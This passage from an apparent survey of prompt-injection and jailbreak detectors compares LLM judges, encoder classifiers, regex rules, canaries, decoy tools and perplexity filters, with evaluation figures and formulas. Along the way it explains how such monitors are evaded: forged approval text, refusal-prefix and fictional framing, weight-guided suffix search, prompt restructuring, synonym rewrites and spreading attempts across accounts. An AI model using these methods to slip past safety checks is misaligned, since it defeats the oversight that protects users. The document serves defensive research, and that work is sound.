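flip rate = attacks caught before the addition and missed after it / attacks caught before it.

Each attack is its own control, so a difference between its two verdicts can't come from one set of attacks being harder than another. Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. The judge's miss rate rose by ten percentage points, but 41 of its verdicts changed, with 31 attacks newly missed and 10 newly caught. If the addition had been as likely to help the judge as to hurt it, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand tests.

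The encoders' true flip rates may be above zero. Prompt Guard had no flips among the 93 attacks it had caught, and ProtectAI had none among its 67. The exact binomial method gives 95% intervals that reach up to 3.9% and 5.4%, respectively. The judge had 31 flips out of 61, which gives an interval of 38% to 64%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the encoders. The true intervals are probably wider, because the 210 attacks come from only seven categories and are not fully independent.

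Some judges also change their verdicts without an attack. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same inputs to five language-model judges several times, and between 4.8% and 8.6% of the verdicts on a moderation task changed. A flip rate in that range is therefore not evidence of an attack. Biswas's judge should vary less because its verdict comes from a probability rather than a sampled answer, and its 51% flip rate is far above that range in any case.

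Current judges may not do as badly, since Biswas tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, released in 2024. Li, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models on harmful requests. They added text that told the judge to ignore its question or gave it a reason to approve the request. None of these additions got more than 6% of the blocked requests through. The same judges were easier to fool about phishing emails. Two forged approvals in one email, one posing as the verdict of an earlier moderation check, got 28% to 33% of the flagged emails past the GPT models and 8% to 11% past the GLM models.

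A flip rate also depends on how many attacks the detector caught before the addition. A detector that flags everything never flips, and one that catches three attacks can lose only three. Before the addition, Prompt Guard caught more of the 210 attacks than the judge did, but at these thresholds it also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents and ProtectAI flagged 39.7%, while the judge flagged 0.1%. The encoders caught some of the attacks, and possibly kept flagging some after the addition, because they tend to flag documents of any kind.

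The test used one fixed addition, written to fool a judge, so zero flips shows only that this particular text did not work on the encoders. Both encoders missed more injections when Biswas used an automatic rewriter to make them read like ordinary prose. The judge comparison was also exploratory. Biswas planned it only after seeing the main results, and asks for a replication before anyone treats it as established.

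### The judge was better at finding the attacks

Resisting an order doesn't help a detector much if it can't tell attacks from harmless text. On the 150 attacks that tried to transform the assistant's answer, the judge was much better than the encoders at telling the two apart.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed at the preset threshold | Harmless documents flagged there | Attacks missed after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless documents |
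|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.62 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.42 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

ProtectAI's AUROC of 0.42 is worse than guessing. At their preset thresholds, the encoders seem to miss fewer attacks than the judge, but only because they flag so many harmless documents. When Biswas set the thresholds to allow 1% false positives on those documents, the encoders missed nearly all the attacks. No threshold would fix this, because their scores for attacks and harmless text overlap too much.

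Biswas attributes the judge's failure entirely to its threshold. That is plausible, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves room to lower the threshold. But the experiment that reset the thresholds did not include the judge, so its miss rate at 1% false positives is unknown.

The gap was smaller when the injected text was harmful in itself. On the 60 scam and misinformation attacks, Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.894 and the judge's was 0.929. This fits the explanation that Prompt Guard responds to what an instruction contains and very little to whether somebody planted it in a document.

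Li, Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on other data. They tested whether detectors could recognise tool-call results containing an instruction meant to change the assistant's behaviour. Their five judges caught 95% to 98% of the injections with no false positives among 100 harmless results. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 64% with 5% false positives, and the smaller one caught 11% with 4% false positives. These injections asked for openly harmful actions, so they should have been easier for the encoders to detect than most of Biswas's attacks.

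The evidence covers particular released classifiers and doesn't show that every encoder must do this badly. *Do Encoders Suffice?* compared detectors that decide whether a model's answer is harmful, using 563,216 question-answer pairs. A fine-tuned encoder called Ettin beat Llama Guard 3 and 4 and some judges on data unlike its training set, though it scored below the strongest. The judges that labelled its training data agreed only modestly better than chance, so the labels were noisy. Recognising a harmful answer is a different task from recognising a harmless-sounding instruction in the wrong place, but the result suggests that training data limits these encoders at least as much as their design does.

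### A classifier that is also a language model

The second study, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), tested four detectors that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. These detectors read a harmful request and a model's answer and decide whether the answer complies, much as an output guardrail would. The test used 596 answers that three annotators had already labelled, with the majority label taken as correct. Three of the detectors were small general models prompted as judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Microsoft's Phi family. The fourth was a dedicated classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

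Gao took the harmful answers that each detector had caught and surrounded them with harmless-looking text, leaving the answers unchanged. One version put a refusal before the answer, another added pleasantries before and after it, and two more presented it as educational material or as dialogue from a novel. Gao was testing evasion, whereas Biswas's addition attempted hijacking.

| Detector | Harmful answers caught, of about 270 | Flipped by a refusal in front | Flipped by at least one framing | 95% interval for the previous column |
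|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 2% to 6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 38.9% | 57.1% | 49% to 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 69% to 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 87.5% | 100% | 79% to 100% |

The totals of 270 and 263 follow from Gao's published rates, and the intervals are exact binomial intervals for the counts. Even the widest interval leaves a large gap between the judges and the classifier. But the 100% figure rests on only 16 answers, because the smallest judge had missed 94% of the harmful answers before Gao changed anything. Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, and better ones might have raised these catch rates.

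The classifier also flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. This could make its verdicts harder to flip, but it can't be the main reason for its resistance, because Phi flagged nearly as many (about 13%) and still lost more than half of its catches.

Two people independently labelled 80 framed answers that had flipped, to check that they were still harmful. They disagreed on five, but after a review of those, all 80 counted as harmful. In two of the disagreements, the refusal at the start of the answer had misled one labeller too.

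Gao then attacked the classifier harder. A search through a library of framings, guided by the classifier's own score, flipped 1 of 15 verdicts. The study's claim that surface attacks succeed at most 6.7% of the time rests on this result, but with so few cases the interval runs from 0.2% to 32%. Another search used the classifier's weights to find the changes to a short appended string that would lower its score fastest. It flipped 21 of 30 verdicts, or 70%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 86%. The classifier had given each answer a probability above 0.9 of being harmful, so these were not borderline cases. The search was short by the usual standards, and Gao treats 70% as a lower bound.

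This last attack was not tried on the judges, so it doesn't show that the classifier is weaker than they are. But it shows that resistance to familiar framings is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who has the weights. The weights of Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detector are also public.

The dedicated classifier is a fine-tuned language model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built it from Llama 2 13B Chat, a general chat model (*HarmBench*, 2024). In each of 15 rounds, they collected answers on which the classifier and GPT-4 disagreed, added GPT-4's verdicts to the training data, and fine-tuned the original chat model again. The classifier's prompt, printed in the model card for the Center for AI Safety's *HarmBench Llama 2 13b cls*, gives it a role and a list of rules and asks for a yes or a no. Apart from the fine-tuning, the classifier works the same way as a language-model judge.

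Gao's comparison is therefore between language models that differ in training, size and instructions, so it can't show that a detector resists framing because it is not a language model. The resistance most likely comes from training on the right cases. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested their classifier on answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, which is almost the same as Gao's most effective framing. It classified 95.7% of them correctly, while Llama Guard managed only 50.8%, so fine-tuning for safety does not give this resistance by itself. The classifier's high catch rate in Gao's test is also somewhat inflated, because its developers had used the same collection of human-labelled answers to track its progress.

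On a task outside its training, a fine-tuned safeguard model can be easier to fool than a general judge. Li, Huang and colleagues added a sentence to phishing emails saying that the message was a training example and not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 then missed about 32 of the 52 emails it had flagged (62%). Its verdict never changed when they resubmitted an email unaltered, so the added sentence caused all of these misses. With the same sentence added, the five general judges missed between 0% and 28% of the emails they had flagged. On a separate set of injections, the sentence raised the share that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%, a change in the same direction as Biswas's result.

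Injected text does move some encoders' decisions in the attacker's favour. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five systems that sort news articles into four topics, using injected text that named the attacker's chosen topic. One system was an encoder trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. It picks the topic whose description best follows from the article. Across 200 articles, each with 15 versions of the attack, the injected text moved this encoder to the attacker's topic 859 times. It moved two general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, 426 and 550 times respectively.

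This attack works even if the encoder doesn't follow instructions, because the encoder treats a note claiming that the article is world news as evidence for the statement "this is world news". Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detector learned their labels from examples of attacks and harmless text, so they don't compare the text with a written description of each label. A claim that a text is safe can't affect their verdict in the same direct way, and its effect depends on how often similar claims appeared in the attacks they were trained on.

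## Fixed rules, planted tokens and perplexity thresholds

Fixed rules avoid even this indirect influence because they don't learn from examples or interpret text. A rule only compares characters with a pattern, so a claim that the text is safe is just more characters to compare. But many injections have no fixed pattern to match.

### What a rule matches and what it guarantees

A regular expression describes a set of strings. In the textbook design, software turns the expression into a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads the text one character at a time and moves between states according to a table. The text determines which states the machine enters but can't change the table, so the machine processes an instruction to report "no match" as ordinary characters and doesn't follow it.

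Developers usually collect such rules in a signature list. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes one that combines regular expressions with proximity rules, which fire when certain words occur close together. The signatures cover attempts to cancel the model's instructions, give it an unrestricted role, or extract its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The software normalises the text before checking it against the signatures. Depending on how confident the match is, it passes the text on with a warning, replaces the matching passage with a placeholder, or blocks the whole input.

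A signature list always flags text that contains a listed pattern, but guarantees nothing about other text. An allow-list blocks everything except what it names, so it also stops attacks that nobody foresaw. It works well for fields with few legitimate values, such as a date or a country code. Nobody can list every legitimate email, so allow-lists are of little use for free text and more useful for tool calls.

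A canary is a secret string that the developer plants, usually in the system prompt, and that should never appear in an output. Ordinary code searches each output for it. A random string won't turn up in an answer by accident, so a match is strong evidence that the model is leaking its instructions. The attacker also can't look the string up. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) assumes an attacker who has read the defence's source code and knows its thresholds, but not the operator's canaries.

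The guarantee covers only the exact string. If the model translates or paraphrases its instructions, the canary may not appear in the output, and the code would miss the leak. The code also misses injections that don't reveal the system prompt, such as one that only makes an assistant send an email.

Munirathinam's open-source tool, prompt-shield, applies the same idea to an agent's tools. The operator adds decoy tools with names that suggest administrator access, and the guardrail treats any call to one as a confirmed injection. Munirathinam claims 100% precision for this, reasoning that no harmless request leads to these tools. But that is an assumption about how models behave, and a confused model could call a decoy without any attack. The decoy detector has so far passed only unit tests, which check that the code works. It also fires on text that mentions a decoy's name, as a harmless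 manual might. The tool's five default decoy names are public, so attackers can learn them if the operator doesn't change the defaults.

### Fixed formats and meanings

Some cloud access keys have a known prefix followed by a known number of capital letters and digits, so one regular expression can match every key of that type and very little else. An instruction to ignore the user has no such format. It can be written as a command, a correction, a note from a colleague or a change of procedure, in any language, and the same words may be harmless in a security manual. A list of wordings is therefore never complete, and broader patterns also match more harmless text.

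Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's rules, without its other detectors, on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. On average across the benchmarks, the rules caught about 99% of attempts to extract data, which tend to contain web addresses or account identifiers. They caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions. They caught an average of about 37% of injected instructions that read like ordinary requests, with rates ranging from 12% to 75% between tests.

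That weakest class is the one that matters most for an assistant that reads mail, because ordinary emails are full of requests.

### How much rules catch

The first version of Munirathinam's paper, from April 2026, proposed seven detection techniques borrowed from other fields. The July revision also tests the plain rules those techniques are meant to supplement. Munirathinam developed the tool being tested, but most of the test sets came from other people.

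| Test set | Attacks flagged by the rules | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| deepset, mostly paraphrased attacks | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| Sample from the LLMail-Inject email contest | 978 of 1,000 | none in the set |
| AgentDojo task descriptions | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection templates | 128 of 200 | 0 of 8 |
| Garak, a vulnerability scanner | 3,294 of 5,968 | not tested |
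| InjecAgent, hostile tool results | 1,796 of 2,108 | not tested |

The same rules had an F1 of 0.03 on deepset and 0.99 on the contest emails, so no single score describes rule-based detection. The contest emails mostly used explicit override phrases, which the rules were written to match, while the deepset attacks avoided such phrases. The contest result is also weak evidence of how well the rules detect successful attacks, since most contest emails never got the assistant to act. Detection also depended on wording within InjecAgent, where the rules caught 85.2% of cases overall but only 38.8% of a group that asks for a harmful action without an override phrase.

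Other rule sets vary just as widely. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports on 75 hand-written patterns in ten attack categories. Of the alarms they raised, 99.2% were real, but they caught only 14.1% of attacks, for an F1 of 0.25. In *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*, Alzahrani (2026) used regular expressions that caught 70% of the attacks in a public collection of injections with a precision of 82%, for an F1 of 0.75. On 1,000 prompts from another dataset, InjectBench, the F1 was 0.78, but this was not an independent test because Alzahrani had derived the rules from InjectBench samples. The F1 fell to 0.70 with disguised characters.

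A precision of 82% means that nearly one alarm in five was false. Alzahrani's examples include a programming request to override a variable and a request to summarise an earlier system message, each of which shared a word with the attack patterns.

Testing a detector on its developer's own examples can be especially misleading. In *Separating Detection Authority From Enforcement Authority in LLM Security*, hacker792559 (2026) tested 174 patterns from a package they maintain. The patterns caught 96.9% of 65 attacks that hacker792559 had written, but only 8.7% of 1,000 jailbreaks collected from forums and chat groups. They also flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts, so a collected jailbreak was only about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless prompt. Many of these jailbreaks were long role-play scenarios, unlike most injections.

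Researchers now often use rules as a baseline. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares seven detectors and includes a rule-based one only as a lower-bound reference. Rules can still save work in a larger system. When Alzahrani combined regular expressions with a small trained classifier, the rules made 62% of the detections and reduced the classifier's load by 45%.

### Stretching the rules

Several of Munirathinam's seven techniques are meant to make fixed methods less literal. One comes from bioinformatics, where researchers align genetic sequences despite mutations and gaps. The detector aligns the words of a text with known attack phrases. It gives 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a listed synonym, and deducts 1 for a mismatch or an extra word. An exact copy of a five-word attack phrase would score 15 points. A paraphrase that keeps three of the words, replaces two with listed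 synonyms and adds one filler word would score 12.

Aligning words lets one signature cover many sentences. It raised the number of deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no new false alarms on that set. On a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. The method still depends on a list that attackers can read. When Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from that list, detections fell from 19 to none.

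Another technique looks for a change of author. It divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of capital letters. A large difference between neighbouring windows suggests that somebody inserted text. Combined with the rules, this detector scored a perfect F1 on 80 documents that Munirathinam had built knowing how it worked. Munirathinam then tested it on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained injections in the same businesslike tone as the surrounding text. The detector caught none of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. Adding the rules and the alignment detector raised the total caught to 22 of 30.

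Munirathinam's fatigue tracker detects repeated attempts instead of particular words. When one source sends many inputs that score just below the threshold, the tracker lowers the threshold for that source. In a test, ten inputs scoring 0.65 passed a threshold of 0.7, and the tracker blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. This could hinder attackers who improve their text by trial and error, but the tracker counts each source separately, so an attacker could spread the attempts across many accounts. The decoy tools are the fourth technique Munirathinam has implemented. The remaining three techniques are still proposals: a prediction market for weighting detectors, a frequency analysis of perplexity, and tracking where data came from.

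### Perplexity and the problem of averages

A perplexity filter needs no list of attack phrases. It flags text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it,

PPL(*x*) = 2^(−(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)).

A token with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise. Using natural logarithms and the exponential function instead gives the same perplexity.

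The filter uses a language model only to compute probabilities, and ordinary code compares the result with a threshold. Because the model doesn't generate the verdict, an instruction in the text can't make it output "safe". But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so an attacker who controls a whole document has some influence over how predictable its parts appear, and therefore over the score.

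Averaging creates another weakness. Suppose a text has 90 ordinary tokens with 1.5 bits of surprise each and 10 odd tokens with 10 bits each. The average is

(90 × 1.5 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 2.35 bits,

which gives a perplexity of about 5.1. The ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of 2.8 and the odd ones alone have 1,024, so the long ordinary part almost hides the short odd one.

The first filters, from 2023, targeted attacks that append machine-optimised gibberish to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that one of them worked best with a perplexity threshold near 1,000, which nearly 90% of the gibberish strings exceeded. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes another 2023 proposal that also scored chunks of text separately, so that a long, ordinary prompt couldn't hide a strange passage.

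A sliding-window filter computes the perplexity of every run of *w* consecutive tokens and keeps the highest value. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives the rule as

PPLmax(*x*) = maxⱼ PPL(*x*ⱼ … *x*ⱼ₊*w*₋₁),

where the model still reads all the earlier text when it assigns the probabilities. In the example, a ten-token window that covers exactly the odd passage has a perplexity of 1,024. A 50-token window containing the same passage averages only 3.2 bits, for a perplexity of 9.2. The repair works only if the window is not much longer than the passage it is meant to find.

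*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) gives the settings of one such filter. The filter uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 50-token windows that start every 25 tokens. It flags a text whose overall perplexity is below 5 or above 100, whose window scores have a standard deviation above 20, or whose highest window score is more than five times the lowest. The example text would pass all these checks. Its overall perplexity is just above 5, and its highest window score is at most 3.3 times its lowest.

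Shorter windows cause more false alarms because ordinary text also contains improbable passages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without being malicious. Assistants that read technical documents routinely process such material.

### Why fluent attacks pass

Windowing does not help when the hostile passage reads like ordinary language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* found that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. Four attacks based on optimised strings almost never succeeded against a filter with a ten-token window, but an attack with natural wording remained effective.

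Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. They ran each prompt with six open models and five thresholds, and the filter detected none of them in the resulting 3,000 records. Because these records reuse the same 100 prompts, they are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent attacks would be. Even if the prompts were a random sample, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3.6%. The paper also defines its attacks as having perplexity in the range of ordinary text, which makes a low detection rate almost certain. The more informative finding is that such prompts were easy to collect, even though none were written to defeat the filter.

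Malicious documents can look unusual when the attacker ignores the filter. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) compared 100 malicious documents with 100 clean ones from a collection of financial texts, again using GPT-2. The average perplexity was 154.1 for the malicious documents and 46.6 for the clean ones. But an attacker who expected the filter removed this advantage with a simple change. Even without that change, the malicious documents' average was far below the threshold of 1,000 that worked for detecting gibberish.

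### A proof about finite guardrails

Rules and thresholds can be improved after each failure, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

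In the 2025 preprint of the article, Vassilev begins with an idealised system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text. The proof represents a guardrail as a checker, *C*(*T*, *p*), which returns 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The argument then follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

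1. Choose a number *n*. For an unacceptable prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*.
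4. Writing *n* into this program takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever produced an *x*, it would be a short program that outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified. So the program never finishes, and the checker can't verify *T* for any unacceptable prompt.

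Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so Vassilev gives a second version for finite prompts. In principle, someone could then check every possible prompt, but there are far too many to test in practice.

The proof as written supports a weaker conclusion than NIST's summary. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything is useless in practice, but it is finite and lets no hostile prompt through. Step 3 also assumes a procedure for recognising unacceptable prompts, since the program has to search through them. To show that every useful guardrail lets some attack through, the proof would need another step connecting the unverifiable statement to a wrong decision by the guardrail.

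Vassilev also argues informally that language is ambiguous and people can hide an intention in practically unlimited ways, while a policy has a limited number of rules. This argument is more persuasive, and the coverage results for rules and perplexity filters fit it well. But it applies equally to guardrails that are language models, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of detector over another.

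Neither argument establishes how much effort an attack takes. NIST notes that the proof includes no method for finding a successful prompt, and Vassilev points out that prompts that beat an old set of rules may fail against an updated one. The recommended response is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is for a new attack to take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Whether a particular guardrail achieves this has to be measured.

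The proof also doesn't undermine a rule with a narrow target. A program can always determine whether a finite output contains an exact copy of a particular access key, so no prompt can get an exact copy past the search. An attacker has to extract the key in a different form or through a channel the rule doesn't inspect.

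## Classifiers trained to recognise injected text

A trained classifier replaces the hand-written list with weights learned from examples. Its developer collects texts labelled as attacks or harmless, and a program adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The classifier can then catch wordings that nobody listed, but it also learns accidental patterns in the examples, which an attacker can exploit.

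### From text to score

The simplest design counts words. Its usual form, TF-IDF, gives each term in a text the value

(occurrences in the text) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of training texts and *n* is the number that contain the term. Words that appear almost everywhere get a value near zero, and rarer words count for more. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, then combines these values into an estimated probability that the text is an attack:

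*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Each *x* is the value of one term, each *w* is that term's weight, learned in training, and *b* is a constant. The guardrail blocks the text if *p* ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the text when *z* is zero or more.

Word counts treat synonyms as unrelated. A second design therefore starts with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, use a compact model that represents any prompt as 384 numbers. They average the vectors of the prompt's *n* tokens,

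*e* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*,

and scale the result to length 1. The embedding model stays fixed. Only the small classifier that reads the 384 numbers learns from labelled attacks, and it can be the same logistic regression.

The third design is a fine-tuned encoder. Training also changes the network that produces the vectors, so the vectors can come to emphasise whatever separates the two labels. The last layer usually produces one number for "attack" and one for "harmless". The formula for *p* still applies, with *z* as the difference between these two numbers.

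In all three designs, training has fixed the weights before the hostile text arrives. The text only supplies input values, so the classifier processes an order to return "harmless" as features, like any other text. Suppose an email's wording scores 3 points for phrases common in attacks and −1 for ordinary office language, and *b* is −1. Then *z* is 1 and *p* is 0.73, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks the email. If the attacker adds an order to let the email through, and such orders were common in the training attacks, the order might add 0.8 points and raise *p* to 0.86. But if the attacker instead rewrites the injection so that its phrases add only 1 point, *p* falls to 0.27 and the email passes.

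Better training can make such rewriting harder, but it can't remove every overlap between injected and legitimate text. If a colleague and an attacker send identical requests, a classifier that uses only the text must flag both or neither.

### Token noise and restructured prompts

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven small classifiers on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The best one, an ensemble of decision trees, caught 95.9% of harmful test prompts at its default threshold of 0.25, and took less than a tenth of a second per prompt on average. They then tested it on types of attack that were not in its training data.

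Reflex-Guard caught all 60 prompts that had strings of token noise attached, with an average score of 0.79. The noise carries little meaning, so the harmful request still dominates the embedding. A perplexity filter, by contrast, catches such prompts by detecting the noise itself. Reflex-Guard caught none of the 60 prompts restructured with DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into parts and rebuilds it inside a harmless-looking frame. Their average score was 0.05. The frame changes the meaning of the whole prompt, so it moves the embedding much further than noise does.

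Ahmed and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to 0.03 when restructured prompts are likely. They report that this catches all 60 of these prompts and flags none of 2,000 harmless ones, but their figures contradict each other. Most of the restructured prompts reportedly score between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold. The highest reported score for a harmless test prompt is 0.027, yet the precision reported at 0.25 implies that about 124 harmless prompts scored above 0.25. The paper therefore gives no reliable evidence that the lower threshold works. Its finding that the detector misses restructured prompts at the default threshold is more credible, since all their reported scores are far below 0.25.

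Reflex-Guard's tests used harmful requests but no instructions hidden in documents. Hidden instructions could be harder for this design to detect, because they often have no harmful meaning for the embedding to capture. In a long document, the injection would also make up only a small share of the tokens being averaged.

### Over-defence and the attempt to train it away

If attacks in the training data often contain the word "ignore" and harmless texts seldom do, a classifier can do well in training by reacting to that word alone. This leads to over-defence, where the classifier flags harmless text as an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, which version 2 of ProtectAI's detector labelled as an injection. The network gave "ignore" far more attention than the other words in the question.

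To measure the problem, they built a set of 339 harmless prompts called NotInject. They first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and calculated

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*),

where *R* is a word's rank and 1 is the most frequent word. A large difference marks a word that is much more typical of attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks. The model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, 113 sentences of each kind, and people checked them.

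Four open classifiers, including ProtectAI's detector and the first Prompt Guard, each classified less than 60% of the NotInject prompts correctly. Li and Liu compare this with 50% for random guessing. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%, and a score on it means little without the share of attacks the detector catches. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject, but both were weaker at catching attacks, which partly explains their high scores.

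Li and Liu's remedy looks for the biased words inside the classifier itself:

1. Train an encoder on labelled examples, here 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections.
2. Give the trained encoder every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of one to three of the flagged tokens.
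4. Add these texts to the training data and train again.

The resulting classifier, PIGuard, was originally called InjecGuard. Its accuracy averaged more than 83% across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject, which was 30.8% better than the next best open classifier.

The method never trains on NotInject itself, but the sentences it does train on are similar. The same model wrote both sets from the same prompt, with the same pattern of one to three trigger words. Some of PIGuard's gain may therefore come from recognising that style of sentence. PIGuard also flagged many harmless tool outputs in Liu's replay of agent tasks, which supports this suspicion.

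Prompt Guard 2 errs in the other direction, by missing attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test in which it ranked attacks above harmless texts more reliably than PIGuard did, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.85. At the default thresholds, however, it caught only 13.6% of the attacks, compared with PIGuard's 35.6%. It flagged just 0.08% of harmless texts, so its threshold was much stricter than most operators would need.

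Further training on similar examples changed this quickly. After one pass through the new training data, Prompt Guard 2 caught 87.6% of attacks in held-out texts and flagged 0.05% of harmless ones. After three passes it caught 92.9%, but flagged 4.7% of harmless texts. During this training, the classifier learned a shortcut based on which website hosted a text. Shire and Kim likewise attribute over-defence to surface features that happen to accompany a label, and recommend adding training examples that target the fault. Such examples can correct a shortcut once someone has noticed it, but each new dataset can introduce others.

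### How the ranking changes with the test data

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) of the University of Nottingham tested all three designs on data unlike the training set. They trained each detector on 694 prompts from two collections of jailbreak material and one of injections; 504 of the prompts were attacks. They repeated the training on three random splits of the data and averaged the results.

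The word-frequency detector used single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The embedding detector used the same compact model as Reflex-Guard with logistic regression. The encoders were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two descendants of BERT. Besides a test set from the same sources as the training data, there were three shifted ones:

- 384 harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions
- 339 injections and the 339 harmless NotInject prompts
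- 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts from a separate injection benchmark called Qualifire

The cells below give the percentage of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, in that order.

| Detector | Same sources as training | Harmful requests | Injections against NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28, 62, 68 | 11, 28, 40 | 23, 54, 75 | 4, 15, 28 |
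| Fixed embeddings | 51, 71, 86 | 19, 41, 53 | 1, 10, 17 | 6, 24, 41 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 55, 96, 98 | 44, 58, 63 | 11, 35, 57 | 10, 31, 47 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 74, 94, 97 | 34, 52, 59 | 35, 60, 64 | 10, 29, 45 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the encoders caught about 95% of familiar attacks but only about 30% of those in Qualifire. At a 1% false-positive rate, none of the four designs caught more than about 10% of the Qualifire attacks. These rates are a best case, because Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold using each test set's scores instead of fixing it in advance.

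On the NotInject test, the word-frequency detector had the best overall score, with a macro-F1 of about 0.81. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for recognising attacks and for recognising harmless prompts. DeBERTa reached 0.73, RoBERTa 0.64 and the fixed embeddings 0.61. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this result to the distinctive vocabulary of the attacks in this test, which makes them easy to separate by counting words. The same detector did badly on the other shifted sets.

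In one variation, they added a few yes-or-no signals for wording such as attempts to override instructions or references to the system prompt. On the NotInject test, this lowered the word-frequency detector's macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62, and the share of attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate from 75% to 14%. The signals flagged the same kinds of words that Li and Liu had put into the test's harmless sentences.

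DeBERTa did better than the word-frequency detector at some thresholds. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 35% of the attacks, compared with 23% for word frequencies. But its results were very unstable, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training splits at a 5% false-positive rate. The choice of a few hundred training prompts could therefore determine whether the detector was useful or poor.

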